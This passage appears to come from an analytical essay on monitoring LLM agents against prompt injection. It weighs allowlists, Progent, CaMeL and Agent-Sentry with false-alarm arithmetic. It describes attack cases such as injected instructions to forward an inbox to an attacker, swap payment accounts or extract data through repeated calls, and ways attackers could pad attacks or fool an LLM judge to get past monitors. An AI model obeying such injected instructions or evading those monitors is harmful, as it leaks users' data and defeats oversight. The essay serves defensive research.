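The formula assumes that false alarms are independent, but in practice they tend to cluster. Raghav (2026), in *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second*, tested a monitor that reads a model's internal activity and warns when an agent is about to leak a secret. Runs in which the agent never leaked had a median of 23 monitored calls. If 5% of calls were flagged independently, about 69% of those runs would have had at least one flag. Clustering concentrated the flags in fewer runs, but the observed figure was still 59%.

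*Passing the Test You Trained On* (Liu, 2026) provides a further check on the formula. It uses AgentDojo, a public benchmark of office, travel, banking and chat tasks, to study classifiers that screen each tool output for injected instructions before the agent reads it. Liu executed the correct tool calls for 97 tasks with no attacker present, which produced 339 harmless outputs, or about 3.5 per task. The middle column of the table below applies the formula to that average.

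| Classifier | Outputs flagged | Tasks with a flag, if independent | Tasks with a flag, measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentinel v2 | 2.1% | 7% | 7.2% |
| ProtectAI v1 | 3.5% | 12% | 12.4% |
| ProtectAI v2 | 30.1% | 71% | 69.1% |
| PIGuard | 29.5% | 71% | 59.8% |
| Prompt Guard 1 | 31.9% | 74% | 53.6% |

The formula is almost exact for the two classifiers with few false alarms. Judging from the percentages, Sentinel v2 flagged seven outputs in seven different tasks, so its flags did not cluster. PIGuard and Prompt Guard 1 disturbed far fewer tasks than the formula predicts. Part of that gap arises because tasks differ in length and the formula uses only the average, but clustering probably explains most of it. ProtectAI v2 flagged about as many outputs as those two but stayed close to the formula, so the per-output rate alone is not enough to predict how many tasks a classifier will disturb.

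False alarms from lists of permitted tools may cluster within tasks more strongly than those from classifiers. *Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation* tested a list of the tools that an LLM predicted each task would need. The list flagged 10.1% of benign calls and 16.2% of benign tasks. AgentDojo runs have three to five calls, so independent errors would have affected between 27% and 41% of tasks. The errors probably cluster because an agent may call a required tool that is missing from the list several times, setting off an alarm each time. A learned allowlist that lacks a legitimate workflow would presumably also produce repeated false alarms. A reviewer who opens one case per run would therefore have fewer cases to review than the per-call rate suggests.

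### Unusual activity and malicious activity

The arithmetic applies to any detector, including one that looks for known attacks. In *Outside the Closed World* (2010), Robin Sommer and Vern Paxson made a wider case against anomaly detection in particular. They wanted to explain why few organisations used machine learning to find network intrusions, even though researchers had published so much on it.

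Part of their answer is that machine learning is better at recognising things similar to its examples than things unlike them. A spam filter is trained on plenty of both spam and ordinary mail, but an anomaly detector is trained only on normal activity and has to treat everything else as a possible attack. This assumes that the examples cover everything normal, which is the "closed world" assumption the title refers to. A learned allowlist in blocking mode depends on the same assumption about its staging runs.

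But much harmless activity is unusual. Sommer and Paxson describe a "semantic gap" between a report that something is abnormal and what the operator needs to know, which is whether it is an attack. In the support-agent example, stealing a customer's details and correcting a faulty summary produced the same kind of log entry. A reviewer would have to open the ticket, read the summary and look at the email address to tell them apart. Each of the 200 daily false alarms therefore takes a lot of work to dismiss, because the alarm itself contains so little useful information.

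Sommer and Paxson also point out that errors do more harm in security than in most areas where machine learning has succeeded. If an online shop recommends the wrong book, the customer ignores it. A false intrusion alarm takes up an analyst's time, and a missed intrusion can do serious damage, so an error rate that would be excellent for recommendations may be too high for intrusion detection.

Their last major complaint is about evaluation. Real network traffic is private, so for years researchers relied on a few public datasets, chiefly simulated traffic that DARPA had commissioned in the late 1990s. Axelsson had already noticed that the detectors in the DARPA tests caught far fewer new attacks, but surprisingly, their false-positive rates did not rise correspondingly. He suspected that the testers had varied the attacks but left the harmless background traffic much the same. A detector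 whose model of normal traffic was too narrow would then look better than it was. An allowlist can also look better than it is if the benign test runs closely resemble the staging runs.

How much of this applies to agents depends on the agent. Sommer and Paxson were writing about network traffic, which varies enormously even within a single network, while a customer-service agent with 15 tools does far fewer kinds of things. They advised researchers using machine learning for security to keep the task narrow and to be clear about which attacks they wanted to catch. An allowlist for one agent with one job follows that advice fairly well. The semantic gap remains, though, because even a very regular agent will sometimes do something harmless for the first time.

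### How rare attacks on agents are

The conclusion that most alarms are false depends as much on the base rate of attacks as on the allowlist, but the worked example's figure of ten attacks a day is invented, and Axelsson called his own base rates subjective.

The best available evidence on how rare attacks are comes from *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang, 2026). It searched 1.2 billion web addresses for phrases typical of prompt injections and confirmed 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages, or about one page in 124,000. An agent that read ten random pages in each run would encounter an injection in about one run in 12,400. With the error rates from the worked example, only about one alarm in 280 would be real, even if the agent obeyed every injection it read.

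Models seldom followed the injected instructions. In 5,200 trials with 13 models, compliance peaked at 8%, for smaller models given plain text, and was between 0.2% and 1.1% when the models were given more of the page's structure. An allowlist checks tool calls, so it can detect an attack only once the agent has started to follow it. The relevant base rate is therefore the share of runs in which an agent reads an injection and acts on it. Many injections would do little harm even if followed. The most common template that Khodayari and colleagues found is an instruction to return random numbers.

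However, agents don't read pages at random. The confirmed injections were on only 285 of 24.8 million hosts, and some had been put in job postings or marketplace listings by third parties. An agent that screens such listings may encounter injections regularly, while one that reads only the company's own stock records may never encounter any. Even if both agents had the same allowlist and error rates, the first agent's alarms could be worth investigating while nearly all of the second's were false. A single precision figure for a type of detector is therefore of little use without a description of what the agent reads.

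The same search is also a counterexample to the simplest version of the argument, that false alarms always far outnumber rare attacks. The phrases matched 20,350 pages, and 48% of these contained a genuine injection. Precision was that high because the false matches, often tutorials or articles about prompt injection, were about as rare as the injections themselves, at roughly one page in 112,000. Khodayari and colleagues achieved this by searching for 3,963 specific phrases, a method that misses any injection worded differently. A learned allowlist has no such description of the attack, so it is hard to see how it could produce so few false alarms.

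Base rates also change. Google ran a similar search on several versions of a public web archive and found 32% more malicious injections in February 2026 than in November 2025. The attempts were mostly crude, and the archive leaves out most social media. In the worked example, a 32% rise in attacks would raise precision from 4.3% to only 5.6%.

A campaign against one company could have a much larger effect. If 217 of the 10,000 daily runs were attacks, half of the alarms would be real. The security team would probably notice the daily total rise from about 209 alarms to about 391, even without knowing which alarms were real. But drift can produce the same jump. An update to one of the agent's tools might send hundreds of harmless runs outside the list, and the team could not tell the update from a campaign by the daily total alone.

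### What low precision leaves open

An alarm can be strong evidence of an attack even when it is probably false. In the worked example, an attack is 45 times as likely as a benign run to raise an alarm (90% divided by 2%). An alarm therefore raises the chance that a run is an attack from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 23, which is still low because attacks are so rare.

Unflagged runs are also safer than the average run, since only one of the 9,791 is an attack. Axelsson noted that when intrusions are rare, the absence of an alarm is almost always right, whatever the detection rate, so this figure is weak evidence of the detector's quality. But the purpose of a gateway that blocks flagged runs is to reduce the number of attacks that get through, here from ten to one.

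Blocking also works without anyone having to believe an alarm. Axelsson's argument relies on a security officer who must believe an alarm before anyone acts on it, whereas a gateway refuses the call whether or not anybody reads the log. In the worked example, it would stop nine of ten attacks and interfere with about 200 ordinary runs, or about 22 for each attack stopped. Blocking is worthwhile if stopping one attack matters more than the trouble caused by 22 wrongly blocked runs, which can't be judged from precision alone. People may still undermine the control, because an operator who receives 200 complaints a day has a strong reason to loosen the list or switch it to logging.

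Low precision is also less of a problem if the alarm only decides which runs get a closer look. Attacks make up 4.3% of the 209 flagged runs, compared with 0.1% of all runs, so a second check on just the flagged runs could have a much higher false-positive rate than the list and still be right most of the time. The second check has to use different information from the list, or it may well make the same mistakes.

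## The case for adding rules from the request and a second check

Supporters of a combined defence argue that past runs can't show whether a new action is legitimate, because the same action may be what the user wants in one task and theft in another. Telling the two apart requires knowing what the user asked for and where each parameter value came from, which a list of recorded sequences and values doesn't include.

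*Agent-Sentry* gives an example from an office assistant. In some tasks, the user asks the agent to email lily.white@gmail.com. In another, the user only wants to delete a calendar event, but hidden text contains an instruction to send Lily a message that the attacker wrote. An allowlist must include her address for the legitimate tasks to work, but then it also lets the attack through.

Harmless calls can also add up to a harmful run. *Towards Practically-Secure Tools for AI Agents* (Adam, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks an agent to set up a project by copying a configuration file from an older one, then to publish the project on GitHub, a site that hosts code. The file contains a private API key, a password for programs, so publishing the project leaks the key. The researchers, at Brown University, saw this happen with the model Claude 4.5 Haiku. They argue that a fixed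 policy for all tasks can't prevent it without a blanket restriction, such as cutting off network access, which users would soon disable.

This is a single observed case with no attacker. It is also hard to catch with checks based on the request, because the user asked for both steps. To stop the leak, a check would have to detect that the file holds a secret and track that secret into the upload.

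### Progent's rules for each request

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) replaces one policy per agent with one policy per task. Each policy is a list of rules that allow or forbid a tool under conditions on its parameter values, such as an exact recipient, a maximum number or a text pattern. The gateway applies the rules that forbid calls first and refuses any call that no rule allows. When it refuses a call, it returns an error message by default so the agent can try something else.

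An LLM writes the first policy from the user's request, before the agent has read anything from outside. It then proposes updates as the agent learns more. In the paper's main example, the user asks the agent to carry out the tasks in an email from Alice titled "TODOs for the week":

1. The first policy permits only a search for that email.
2. The email asks for a summary of the user's recent messages, posted to Slack. The LLM proposes rules that permit reading emails, looking up the user's Slack name and sending Slack messages. This widens the policy, so it needs approval.
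3. The agent learns that the user's Slack name is "alice", and the LLM restricts Slack messages to that recipient. This narrows the policy and takes effect automatically.
4. One of the recent emails contains an injected instruction to forward the inbox to eve@evil.com. If the LLM falls for it and proposes a rule permitting `send_email`, the policy would widen again, and the approver can refuse.

An SMT solver, a program that works out whether logical formulas can be true, compares each proposed policy with the current one. A new policy takes effect without approval only if the current policy already permits every call the new one would permit. Shi and colleagues call this guarantee "monotonic confinement". It doesn't cover harm done with permitted calls, such as when an injection makes the agent pick the attacker's hotel from several valid ones.

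In the latest version of the paper, Shi and colleagues report that Progent cut the share of attacks that succeeded on AgentDojo from 39.9% to 1.0%, with GPT-4o as both the agent and the policy writer. On Agent Security Bench the share fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. The agents completed about as many tasks as they did without Progent.

However, the researchers automatically approved every widening of the policy in these tests to imitate a careless user. The 1.0% therefore measures how well GPT-4o writes policies, not the effect of the guarantee. With updates switched off, the first policy alone reduced successful attacks to 2.5%. When a security-conscious reviewer checked the first policy and every widening, no attack succeeded.

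These approvals are most of the manual work. Only 6% of updates in the AgentDojo tests widened the policy, which Shi and colleagues consider a low burden. But a general rule in those tests already allowed harmless read-only tools in every task, which probably removed a common reason for widening the policy. In the Slack example, the agent needs an approval to get past its first step.

*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) objects that people make mistakes when they write such policies by hand, and that automatic updates depend on an LLM to filter out malicious instructions. The solver resolves the second objection only if somebody reviews the updates that widen a policy and can tell good ones from bad ones.

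Agent-Sentry's designers tested Progent without rules for each request. They gave it one fixed policy per agent and updated the permitted values from benign runs, which made it resemble a learned list of values. On their own collection of varied tasks, it blocked 97.7% of attacks but allowed only 69.2% of benign runs overall and 9.0% of those for the travel agent. Progent was a competitor in this test, so its own designers might have configured it better. Still, the result fits the argument that one list can't serve tasks that need different permissions.

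### CaMeL's plan

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, commits the agent to a plan before it reads any outside material. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes how CaMeL divides the work between two LLMs. The "privileged" LLM sees the user's request but no untrusted content, and writes the plan as a short program. The "quarantined" LLM reads the untrusted content but has no tools, and can only return a value such as a name or a date. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and makes the tool calls.

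Suppose the plan is to read the messages in a channel, have the quarantined LLM find Bob's email address in them, and send a message to that address. An injection in the channel can't add a tool call to the plan, but it can make the quarantined LLM return the attacker's address instead of Bob's.

To deal with altered values, CaMeL tags each value with its sources and the people who may read it. Before each call, a small hand-written function for that tool checks the tags and allows or denies the call. For example, the function for changing a password denies the call unless the new password came from the user. The reader tags could also stop the API key from leaking if somebody had marked the configuration file as private.

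CaMeL therefore firmly guarantees which calls the plan can contain, but its protection against altered values is only as good as the hand-written functions. Writing these functions takes some work. For the four groups of tasks in AgentDojo, Nikolaou and colleagues count 28 policies on tools that change something, plus 46 read-only tools whose output needs tags.

CaMeL also fails many ordinary tasks. *SecureClaw* (2026) reports that none of 629 attacks on AgentDojo succeeded against it, but that it completed only 29 of 97 tasks with no attacker present. Progent completed 59 of the same 97. In a run by Nikolaou and colleagues with Claude Haiku 4.5, CaMeL completed 49 of 97. The remaining 48 divide as follows:

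- In 22 tasks, CaMeL permitted the plan but the plan didn't do what the user wanted.
- In 17 tasks, CaMeL blocked the plan, and so did the researchers' own extension of CaMeL.
- In 9 tasks, only the extension succeeded, mostly because CaMeL blocked calls under rules about who may read what.

A stronger planning model would probably help with the first group. The other two show that written rules also raise false alarms. CaMeL blocked between 17 and 26 of 97 harmless tasks (roughly 18% to 27%). AgentGuardian refused a smaller share, 10% of benign runs, but it was tested on different tasks.

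Some tasks can't be completed with a plan made in advance. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) points out that the two-LLM design can't handle a task whose steps are set out in untrusted data. Alice's to-do email is an example. Progent can complete it because its policy can grow during the run, but someone has to judge whether each addition is legitimate.

CaMeL's functions also check one call at a time, so they can do little to check the order of calls. The extension, CaMeLoT, turns the plan into a set of states and checks it against rules about the whole run before any tool executes. Nikolaou and colleagues tested this on a plan for a security agent that investigates alerts. They made seven unsafe versions of the plan, including one that disconnects a computer before confirming that it is the affected one. CaMeLoT caught all seven, and a simplified CaMeL caught one. The researchers designed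 the versions to go beyond what CaMeL can express, so the test demonstrates the gap but doesn't measure how often it matters.

A learned allowlist could fill part of that gap because it records the order of calls. It would probably block the early disconnection. It would not detect an agent that opens an incident ticket and never closes it, because the fault is a missing call.

### How Agent-Sentry combines the checks

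Agent-Sentry adds fields to every tool call in which the agent must report where each parameter value came from and whether it copied, derived or generated the value. The software removes these fields before the tool runs.

Agent-Sentry connects the tool calls in a graph. If the agent reads an account number in a file and then uses it to pay a bill, an arrow labelled "recipient" runs from `read_file` to `send_money`. Agent-Sentry also marks each source as trusted, like the user's own contacts, or untrusted, like incoming email. An injected action normally has at least one value from an untrusted source, but so do many legitimate actions, which is why the system has three layers.

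The first layer is a classifier that labels each tool call that could change something as "allow", "block" or "ambiguous". One of its two versions uses XGBoost, which combines many small decision trees. This version describes a call with 17 numbers, such as the share of parameter values from untrusted sources, and estimates the probability that the call is malicious. It labels the call "allow" if the probability is below 0.33, "block" if it is 0.66 or higher, and "ambiguous" otherwise.

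The other version has eleven hand-made detectors. One gives a warning if an action directly follows another that never preceded it in benign runs. A search then finds combinations of detector results that occurred only in benign calls, only in attacks, or in both. A call that matches a combination found in both is ambiguous. Unlike a learned allowlist, the classifier allows a call if no combination applies.

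Both versions learn from labelled attacks as well as benign runs, which partly answers Sommer and Paxson's complaint about detectors that learn only from normal activity. But the operator needs a collection of successful injections, which a learned allowlist does not require.

**The list of values.** This layer checks ambiguous calls against an allowlist of parameter values from benign runs. The list covers values that tend to recur, such as recipients, account numbers and file references, and leaves out message texts and web addresses, which change too often. A call passes if its values are on the list and come from trusted sources. The layer sends all other calls to the judge and never blocks any itself.

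The **judge** is an LLM that receives the user's request, the proposed call, the reported sources, a few earlier calls and short excerpts from the untrusted material. It decides whether each value came from ordinary content or from a passage containing instructions. For example, if the user asks the agent to pay the bill in `bills.txt`, the judge should accept the account number printed on the bill but reject one from an added line that says to use another account.

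In the attack that uses Lily's address, the address is on the list of values, but it came from an untrusted tool result. The classifier therefore marks the call as ambiguous, and the call goes to the judge. The judge blocks the email because the user only asked to delete an event.

Agent-Sentry acknowledges two weaknesses. An attacker who forges a complete, ordinary-looking invoice may get past the judge, since the invoice contains no suspicious instructions. Also, the LLM that reports where each value came from is the same one the attacker is trying to manipulate. The system searches the untrusted text for the values themselves, which catches some false reports but not all.

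### Agent-Sentry's results

Agent-Sentry blocked 94.3% of successful injections and allowed about 95% of benign runs on tasks from AgentDojo and AgentDyn, a benchmark with more open-ended tasks. The benign figure is 95.1% in the abstract and 95.4% in the introduction, although both describe the same test. With 126 benign runs, the difference is less than half a run. The paper's figures for the seven individual agents average 96.2%, so "about 95%" is as precise as the evidence allows.

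A bigger problem is that the designers fitted and tested the rules on the same runs. They justify this by noting that people write the policies for Progent and CaMeL with the whole benchmark in view, but seeing a benchmark's tools and data is different from seeing the exact test runs. The table compares this result with tests on new runs. "Public" means AgentDojo and AgentDyn, and "own" means the designers' larger collection of 3,299 benign runs and 2,081 attacks.

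| Fitted on | Tested on | Classifier | Benign runs allowed | Attacks blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public | The same runs | Detectors | about 95% | 94.3% |
| Public | Held-out public runs | Detectors | 87.1% | 93.2% |
| Public, plus a tenth of own | Held-out public runs | XGBoost | 69.1% | 91.2% |
| Own | Public | Detectors | 79.1% | 95.0% |
| Own | Public | XGBoost | 64.4% | 90.9% |
| Own | Held-out own runs | Detectors | 89.3% | 95.3% |
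| Own | Held-out own runs | XGBoost | 96.4% | 96.8% |

The share of attacks blocked stays above 90%, while the share of benign runs allowed varies from 64% to 96%. XGBoost does best when it has thousands of similar runs to learn from and worst when tasks change. The designers explain that users in the public benchmarks often leave every detail to an untrusted file, which looks like an injection to a classifier trained on more specific requests.

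The steady results on attacks are less reassuring than they look, because the classifier had probably learned from attacks with the same goals as those in the test. The designers reused the public benchmarks' 63 injection tasks in their own collection and paired them with new user requests. When they split that collection for testing, they kept different wordings of the same user request on the same side, but they don't describe doing this for the injections.

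The judge also does well without the other layers. On the designers' own collection, it allowed 98.0% of benign runs and blocked 95.4% of attacks, while the full system with XGBoost allowed 96.4% and blocked 96.8%. The layers therefore mainly improve speed. The full system sends only 3.1% of decisions to the judge and adds about 0.07 seconds to a run, compared with 2.4 seconds when the judge checks every action. The layers also make the system less dependent on a well-written prompt. With an untuned prompt, the judge alone allowed 82.0% of benign runs and blocked 75.5% of attacks.

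### The arithmetic of a second check

Agent-Sentry's judge reviews only the ambiguous calls. A simpler arrangement is to send every alarm from a learned allowlist to a second check, which may be a set of rules, a model or a person. The odds that an alarm is real are the number of real alarms for each false one. The second check changes them as follows:

new odds = old odds × (share of true alarms kept ÷ share of false alarms kept)

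If the second check keeps 95% of true alarms and dismisses 95% of false ones, the odds that a remaining alarm is true rise by a factor of 0.95 ÷ 0.05 = 19.

In the earlier example of 10,000 runs a day, the second check keeps about 8.6 of the 9 true alarms and 10 of the 200 false ones, so precision rises from 4.3% to 46%. But the overall detection rate falls from 90% to 85.5%, so the system misses roughly one more attack every two days. If only one run in 10,000 is an attack, the same second check raises precision from 0.4% to about 8%, so most alarms are still false.

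The 95% clearance rate has to hold for the benign runs that the allowlist flags. A check that clears 95% of ordinary benign runs may clear a smaller share of these, because they are the most unusual ones. Some may be unusual in a way that makes both checks flag them wrongly.

Suppose a customer writes in a support ticket, "Please reply to my work address instead." The allowlist flags the reply because the address is new. A check on sources also flags it, because the address came from text that an outsider wrote. The second check would be more likely to clear the agent that rewrites a faulty summary, because the unusual order of calls doesn't affect where the email goes.

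The table shows the effect of such shared errors in the same example. It assumes that the second check can never clear a certain share of the false alarms, but clears 95% of the rest and keeps 95% of the true alarms.

| False alarms that mislead both checks | False alarms left per day | Rise in the odds | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 19-fold | 46% |
| 10% | 29 | 6.6-fold | 23% |
| 20% | 48 | 4-fold | 15% |
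| 50% | 105 | 1.8-fold | 7.5% |

Even a small overlap between the two checks' mistakes removes most of the benefit of adding the second. If the second check also flags a fifth of the first check's false alarms, the odds that an alarm is a real attack can rise at most fivefold, however well the second check handles the rest.

Agent-Sentry's results suggest that the classifier's and the judge's errors partly overlap. The judge alone wrongly refused 8.0% of the GitHub agent's benign runs, but no more than 2.8% for any other agent. The full system with XGBoost also had its highest rate of wrongful refusals on GitHub, at 8.2%. Legitimate GitHub tasks often use values from text that outsiders wrote, which makes both the classifier and the judge more likely to mistake them for attacks. These rates are totals for each agent, so they don't prove that both were wrong about the same runs.

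The judge alone refused only 0.3% of the shopping agent's benign runs, but the full system refused 6.3%. Most of those refusals probably came from the classifier, whose "block" decisions never reach the judge, so the judge can't correct the classifier's false alarms.

Attackers can also create shared errors on purpose. The second check is supposed to keep 95% of true alarms, but it could keep fewer if an injection contains one instruction for the agent and another that causes the judge to clear the call. A deterministic rule about sources is harder to manipulate, although it also refuses the customer with the new work address.

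Google already offers selected customers a layered system of this kind, called Agent Anomaly Detection. It scans the records of all sessions for statistical outliers, and an LLM examines the ones it flags (Help Net Security, *Google’s new agent security system detects tool misuse, loops and rogue behavior*). In some cases, a further layer looks at individual tool calls.

In Google's example, a user asks an inventory agent to show 100 items at a time, and the agent works through the entire catalogue. The statistical scan flags the number of repeated calls. The LLM then reads the exchange, concludes that somebody is copying the catalogue, and reports a critical finding with a probability of 95%. This is an attack only if the company objects to customers downloading its catalogue, and neither the statistics nor the conversation shows whether it does. Google says it is working on a way for its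 own customers to add rules for such cases.

The article gives no error rates, so it doesn't show how many false alarms the LLM removes. The analysis runs separately from the agent to avoid slowing it down. A customer can set the application to block later calls once a finding arrives, but by then the call that caused the alarm has already gone through.

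## Whether agents repeat themselves enough

A learned allowlist blocks any route that the agent did not take in staging, so it raises a false alarm whenever the agent does something legitimate for the first time. Changes to the agent or its tasks cause more false alarms, but even without such changes, some future runs will take a route that staging missed by chance. An operator can estimate how many from the recordings alone.

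### The Good–Turing estimate

The method takes its name from I. J. Good and Alan Turing, who worked together as codebreakers in the Second World War. The chance that the next run follows an unseen path is about the share of recorded runs whose path occurred only once:

chance of an unseen path ≈ N<sub>1</sub> / N

Here *N* is the number of recorded runs, and *N*<sub>1</sub> is the number whose path no other run followed.

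Suppose an operator has 500 recorded runs, removes one, and builds the list from the other 499. The list will refuse the removed run only if no other run followed the same path. If the operator repeats this for all 500 runs, the refused ones are exactly those whose path occurred once. If there are 40 of them, the refusal rate is 8%. The next real run is in the same position as a removed run, so its chance of being unlisted is also about 8%.

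In the deployment with 10,000 runs and 10 attacks a day, the list would then flag about 800 benign runs a day instead of the 200 assumed earlier, and only about 1% of its alarms would be real. For half of them to be real, the false-positive rate would have to be about 0.09%, so only one recorded run in 1,100 could have a path of its own.

More recordings help, but the benefit depends on how the agent's rare behaviour is spread out. Suppose 90% of runs follow a few common routes and the other 10% follow rare ones. The table compares two ways of dividing that 10% among rare routes.

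| Rare routes | Runs unlisted after 500 recordings | After 5,000 recordings |
|---|---|---|
| 20 routes, each taken by 1 run in 200 | 0.8% | almost none |
| 1,000 routes, each taken by 1 run in 10,000 | 9.5% | 6.1% |

In the second case, ten times as much staging removes only about a third of the false alarms. The operator can tell which case applies after the first 500 runs, because about 4 of those runs would take a path that none of the others took in the first case, and about 48 would in the second.

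The estimate assumes that the recorded runs are independent samples of the agent's work, and runs from staging can easily violate this. If testers run every task in a script three times, most paths will occur at least three times, and the estimate will be close to zero no matter how many tasks the script leaves out. In that case, the operator should hold out all the runs of one task and check whether an allowlist built from the remaining runs permits them.

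How often paths repeat also depends on what counts as a path. If a path includes exact parameter values, every run is unique, because each support ticket has a new number. Taking runs out one at a time still works if the operator rebuilds the whole list each time, including its numeric limits and text patterns. The test then measures how well the list covers new runs, not just how often the order of tools repeats.

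### What pruning costs

Pruning removes rare behaviour from the list, so the list refuses that behaviour when it happens again. If a path stays on the list only when at least *m* runs followed it, the estimate becomes:

chance of refusal ≈ (N<sub>1</sub> + 2N<sub>2</sub> + … + mN<sub>m</sub>) / N

*N*<sub>2</sub> is the number of paths that occurred exactly twice, and so on. Paths that occurred exactly *m* times count as refusals because only *m* − 1 runs are left once the operator removes one.

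Suppose that, besides the 40 paths that occurred once, 15 occurred twice and 8 occurred three times. With a threshold of three, the list would refuse 40 + 30 + 24 = 94 runs in 500, or about 19% instead of 8%. The effect in Praetor should be smaller, because it prunes individual states, so a rare path of common states survives.

There is still reason to prune, because a higher threshold makes the parameter limits more reliable. It also lets fewer attacks through, though Dang gives figures only for a threshold of three.

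### Short and long contexts

A shorter context makes behaviour look more repetitive. In the support-agent example, the agent read two tickets in a row in 5 of the 20 staging runs, but never three. Suppose a customer sends a complaint that covers three tickets. A list that looks back one call permits the third `read_ticket`, because that tool has followed itself before, but a list that looks back two calls refuses it, because no recorded run has `read_ticket` after two reads in a row.

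The shorter context is more convenient here, but it also permits any number of further reads. Dang mentions an attack of this kind, in which someone makes the agent call `read_ticket` 100 times to extract data. A list that permits complaints of any length also permits this attack, unless something else limits the number of calls.

Longer contexts also make pruning more severe. With 15 tools and a width of three, Praetor's automaton could have up to 50,625 states. At a width of five, the limit is about 11 million. The agent uses only a tiny fraction of these, but longer contexts still spread the same recordings over more states. A state with five visits may split into one with three and one with two, and Praetor then deletes the one with two.

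### Praetor's choice of three

The table gives Dang's results for each width. The second column averages the five attack families, and the third covers the 200 attacks that begin with three harmless calls.

| Context width | Attacks that succeeded, five families | Attacks that succeeded, harmless openings | Benign runs that failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15% | 100% | not reported |
| 2 | 8.5% | 45% | not reported |
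| 3 | 2.2% | 0% | 2.0% |
| 4 | 2.1% | not reported | 3.2% |
| 5 | 2.0% | not reported | 7.1% |

Dang concludes that three is the best width for agents that do structured work. The attacks with harmless openings support this most strongly, but they are also the least convincing evidence, because Dang gave them three harmless calls specifically to get past defences with a short memory. They stop working at a width of three. With openings of five calls, the best width might well have been larger.

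The average over the five families is better evidence, since those attacks come from a public benchmark. It also drops sharply between widths two and three, then hardly changes. But without figures for benign failures at widths one and two, we don't know how many more of them the improvement causes. If a width of two caused almost none, some operators might accept 8.5% of attacks succeeding, particularly with a second check behind the list.

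The 2.0% benign failure rate is 2 of the 100 runs that Dang held back from staging, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.2% to 7.0%. The 3.2% and 7.1% rates can't come from 100 runs, because 100 runs can only give whole percentages. They may come from a larger test or an average of several, but Dang describes no other test set. An increase makes sense, since longer contexts should cause more refusals, but its size is uncertain.

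Failure rates also understate how often agents make unlisted sequences of calls. Praetor blocked 12 calls in those 100 runs, but the agent usually recovered. Dang attributes 65% of the blocked calls (about eight) to rare tool sequences and the rest to parameter values slightly outside the limits. So up to 8% of the runs may have contained an unlisted sequence, though only 2% failed. In AgentGuardian's test, about 5% of benign runs took an unrecorded route. Both tests were small and used agents with narrow jobs, but they suggest that allowlists built from a few dozen to a few hundred recordings don't cover several percent of runs.

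### Why six?

Researchers had the same trouble choosing a sequence length for system calls. Stide, a later version of the detector that Forrest and colleagues built for Unix programs, stores every sequence of a fixed length from the normal runs and reports any it hasn't stored. It needed a length of at least six to detect something unusual in every recorded intrusion. Other researchers adopted six without knowing why it worked, and one group found that two did just as well on its own data.

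Tan and Maxion (2002), in *Why 6?*, traced the number six to a single recording. They explain it with minimal foreign sequences, which never occur in normal runs although all of their shorter parts do. If normal runs contain "A, B" and "B, C" but never "A, B, C", then "A, B, C" is a minimal foreign sequence of length three. A detector that looks at two calls at a time can't detect it.

They first checked this on artificial data. They inserted minimal foreign sequences, two to nine symbols long, into streams of a million symbols and ran stide on each stream with window lengths from two to fifteen. Stide detected the inserted sequence whenever its window was at least as long as the sequence, and never when it was shorter.

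Then they went back to the original recordings. They tabulated 11 traces from intrusions against the sendmail mail server. In ten of them, the shortest minimal foreign sequence was two calls long, so a window of two would have been enough. The eleventh came from an attack called "decode", and its only minimal foreign sequence was this one:

`fork, connect, close, close, connect, open`

Stide's window is six calls long only because that sequence has six calls. Without that trace, its designers would have chosen a shorter window.

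Tan and Maxion also doubted whether the six calls had anything to do with the attack. Nobody had shown that they did, and the sequence may have looked foreign only because the normal recordings were incomplete. In that case, the researchers' standard setting was based on a false alarm.

The right width for an agent's allowlist depends on attacks that the operator hasn't seen. Normal recordings contain no foreign sequences, so it may be impossible to choose the best width from them alone, as Tan and Maxion point out. An attacker who knows the width may also be able to design an attack whose shortest foreign sequence is longer than that. Tan and Maxion report preliminary results suggesting that this works against detectors like stide.

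Tan and Maxion are less convincing on the drawbacks of too long a window. They say it uses more computing power but doesn't affect accuracy. However, the background data in their artificial tests contained only the most common sequences, all of which stide had already stored, so a false alarm could hardly occur. In *Analyzing and Improving Performance of a Class of Anomaly-based Intrusion Detectors*, Li and Das (2004) make this criticism of stide research in general, saying that most studies implicitly assumed the normal recordings were complete and so ignored false positives, even though incomplete recordings are the main cause of false positives.

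Logic supports Li and Das. If a pair of calls is missing from the recordings, every longer sequence that contains the pair is missing too. A longer window can therefore add alarms but never remove any, except in runs too short to fill it. This applies to both attacks and harmless new sequences, so Praetor's benign failures should rise with window width even without pruning.

### Ten times as many recordings

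Dang also increased the number of staging runs from 500 to 5,000. The share of benign runs that failed fell from 2.0% to 0.2%, while the share of successful attacks rose only from 2.2% to 2.6%. This is the most encouraging result for learned lists, because it suggests the agent's rare routes are few enough to record. If there were thousands of them, failures would have fallen much more slowly.

Part of the improvement probably comes from the pruning threshold. Dang doesn't mention changing it, and three visits are far easier to reach in 5,000 runs than in 500. A larger set of recordings therefore adds new routes and also keeps rare ones that Praetor would previously have deleted.

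Like the figures for the longer contexts, the 0.2% can't be a direct count from 100 test runs. If it was 2 failures in 1,000, the confidence interval would run from about 0.02% to 0.7%. If it was estimated from 100 runs, that is too few to establish a rate that low. Dang also describes the benign runs as 500 in total and doesn't explain where the other 4,500 came from. If they were variations on the first 500, the test runs would be unusually easy to cover.

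Even if the result is correct, it may not be good enough where attacks are very rare. The smaller test had six blocked calls for every failed run. If that ratio still held, a deployment with 10,000 runs a day would have 20 failed runs and about 120 blocked calls. With nine real alarms, precision would be roughly 7%. This is a large improvement on the smaller list, but most alarms would still be false.

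Dang recommends recording about ten times as many runs as in the main tests before turning on strict blocking. A busy customer-service agent may complete 5,000 runs in less than a day, but Dang also wants operators to record them in an isolated test environment with prompts written for the purpose. That means someone has to produce 5,000 realistic and varied tasks, which is much more work than recording the agent's normal use.

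### Agents with open-ended work

Praetor protected the three structured agents better than the travel planner and the research agent, whose tasks vary more. The difference was largest for multi-step data theft, which sequence checks are supposed to stop. Praetor blocked every attempt against the structured agents, but 4.5% succeeded against the travel planner and 6.8% against the research agent. Indirect injections succeeded 12.4% and 18.2% of the time against those two agents, respectively.

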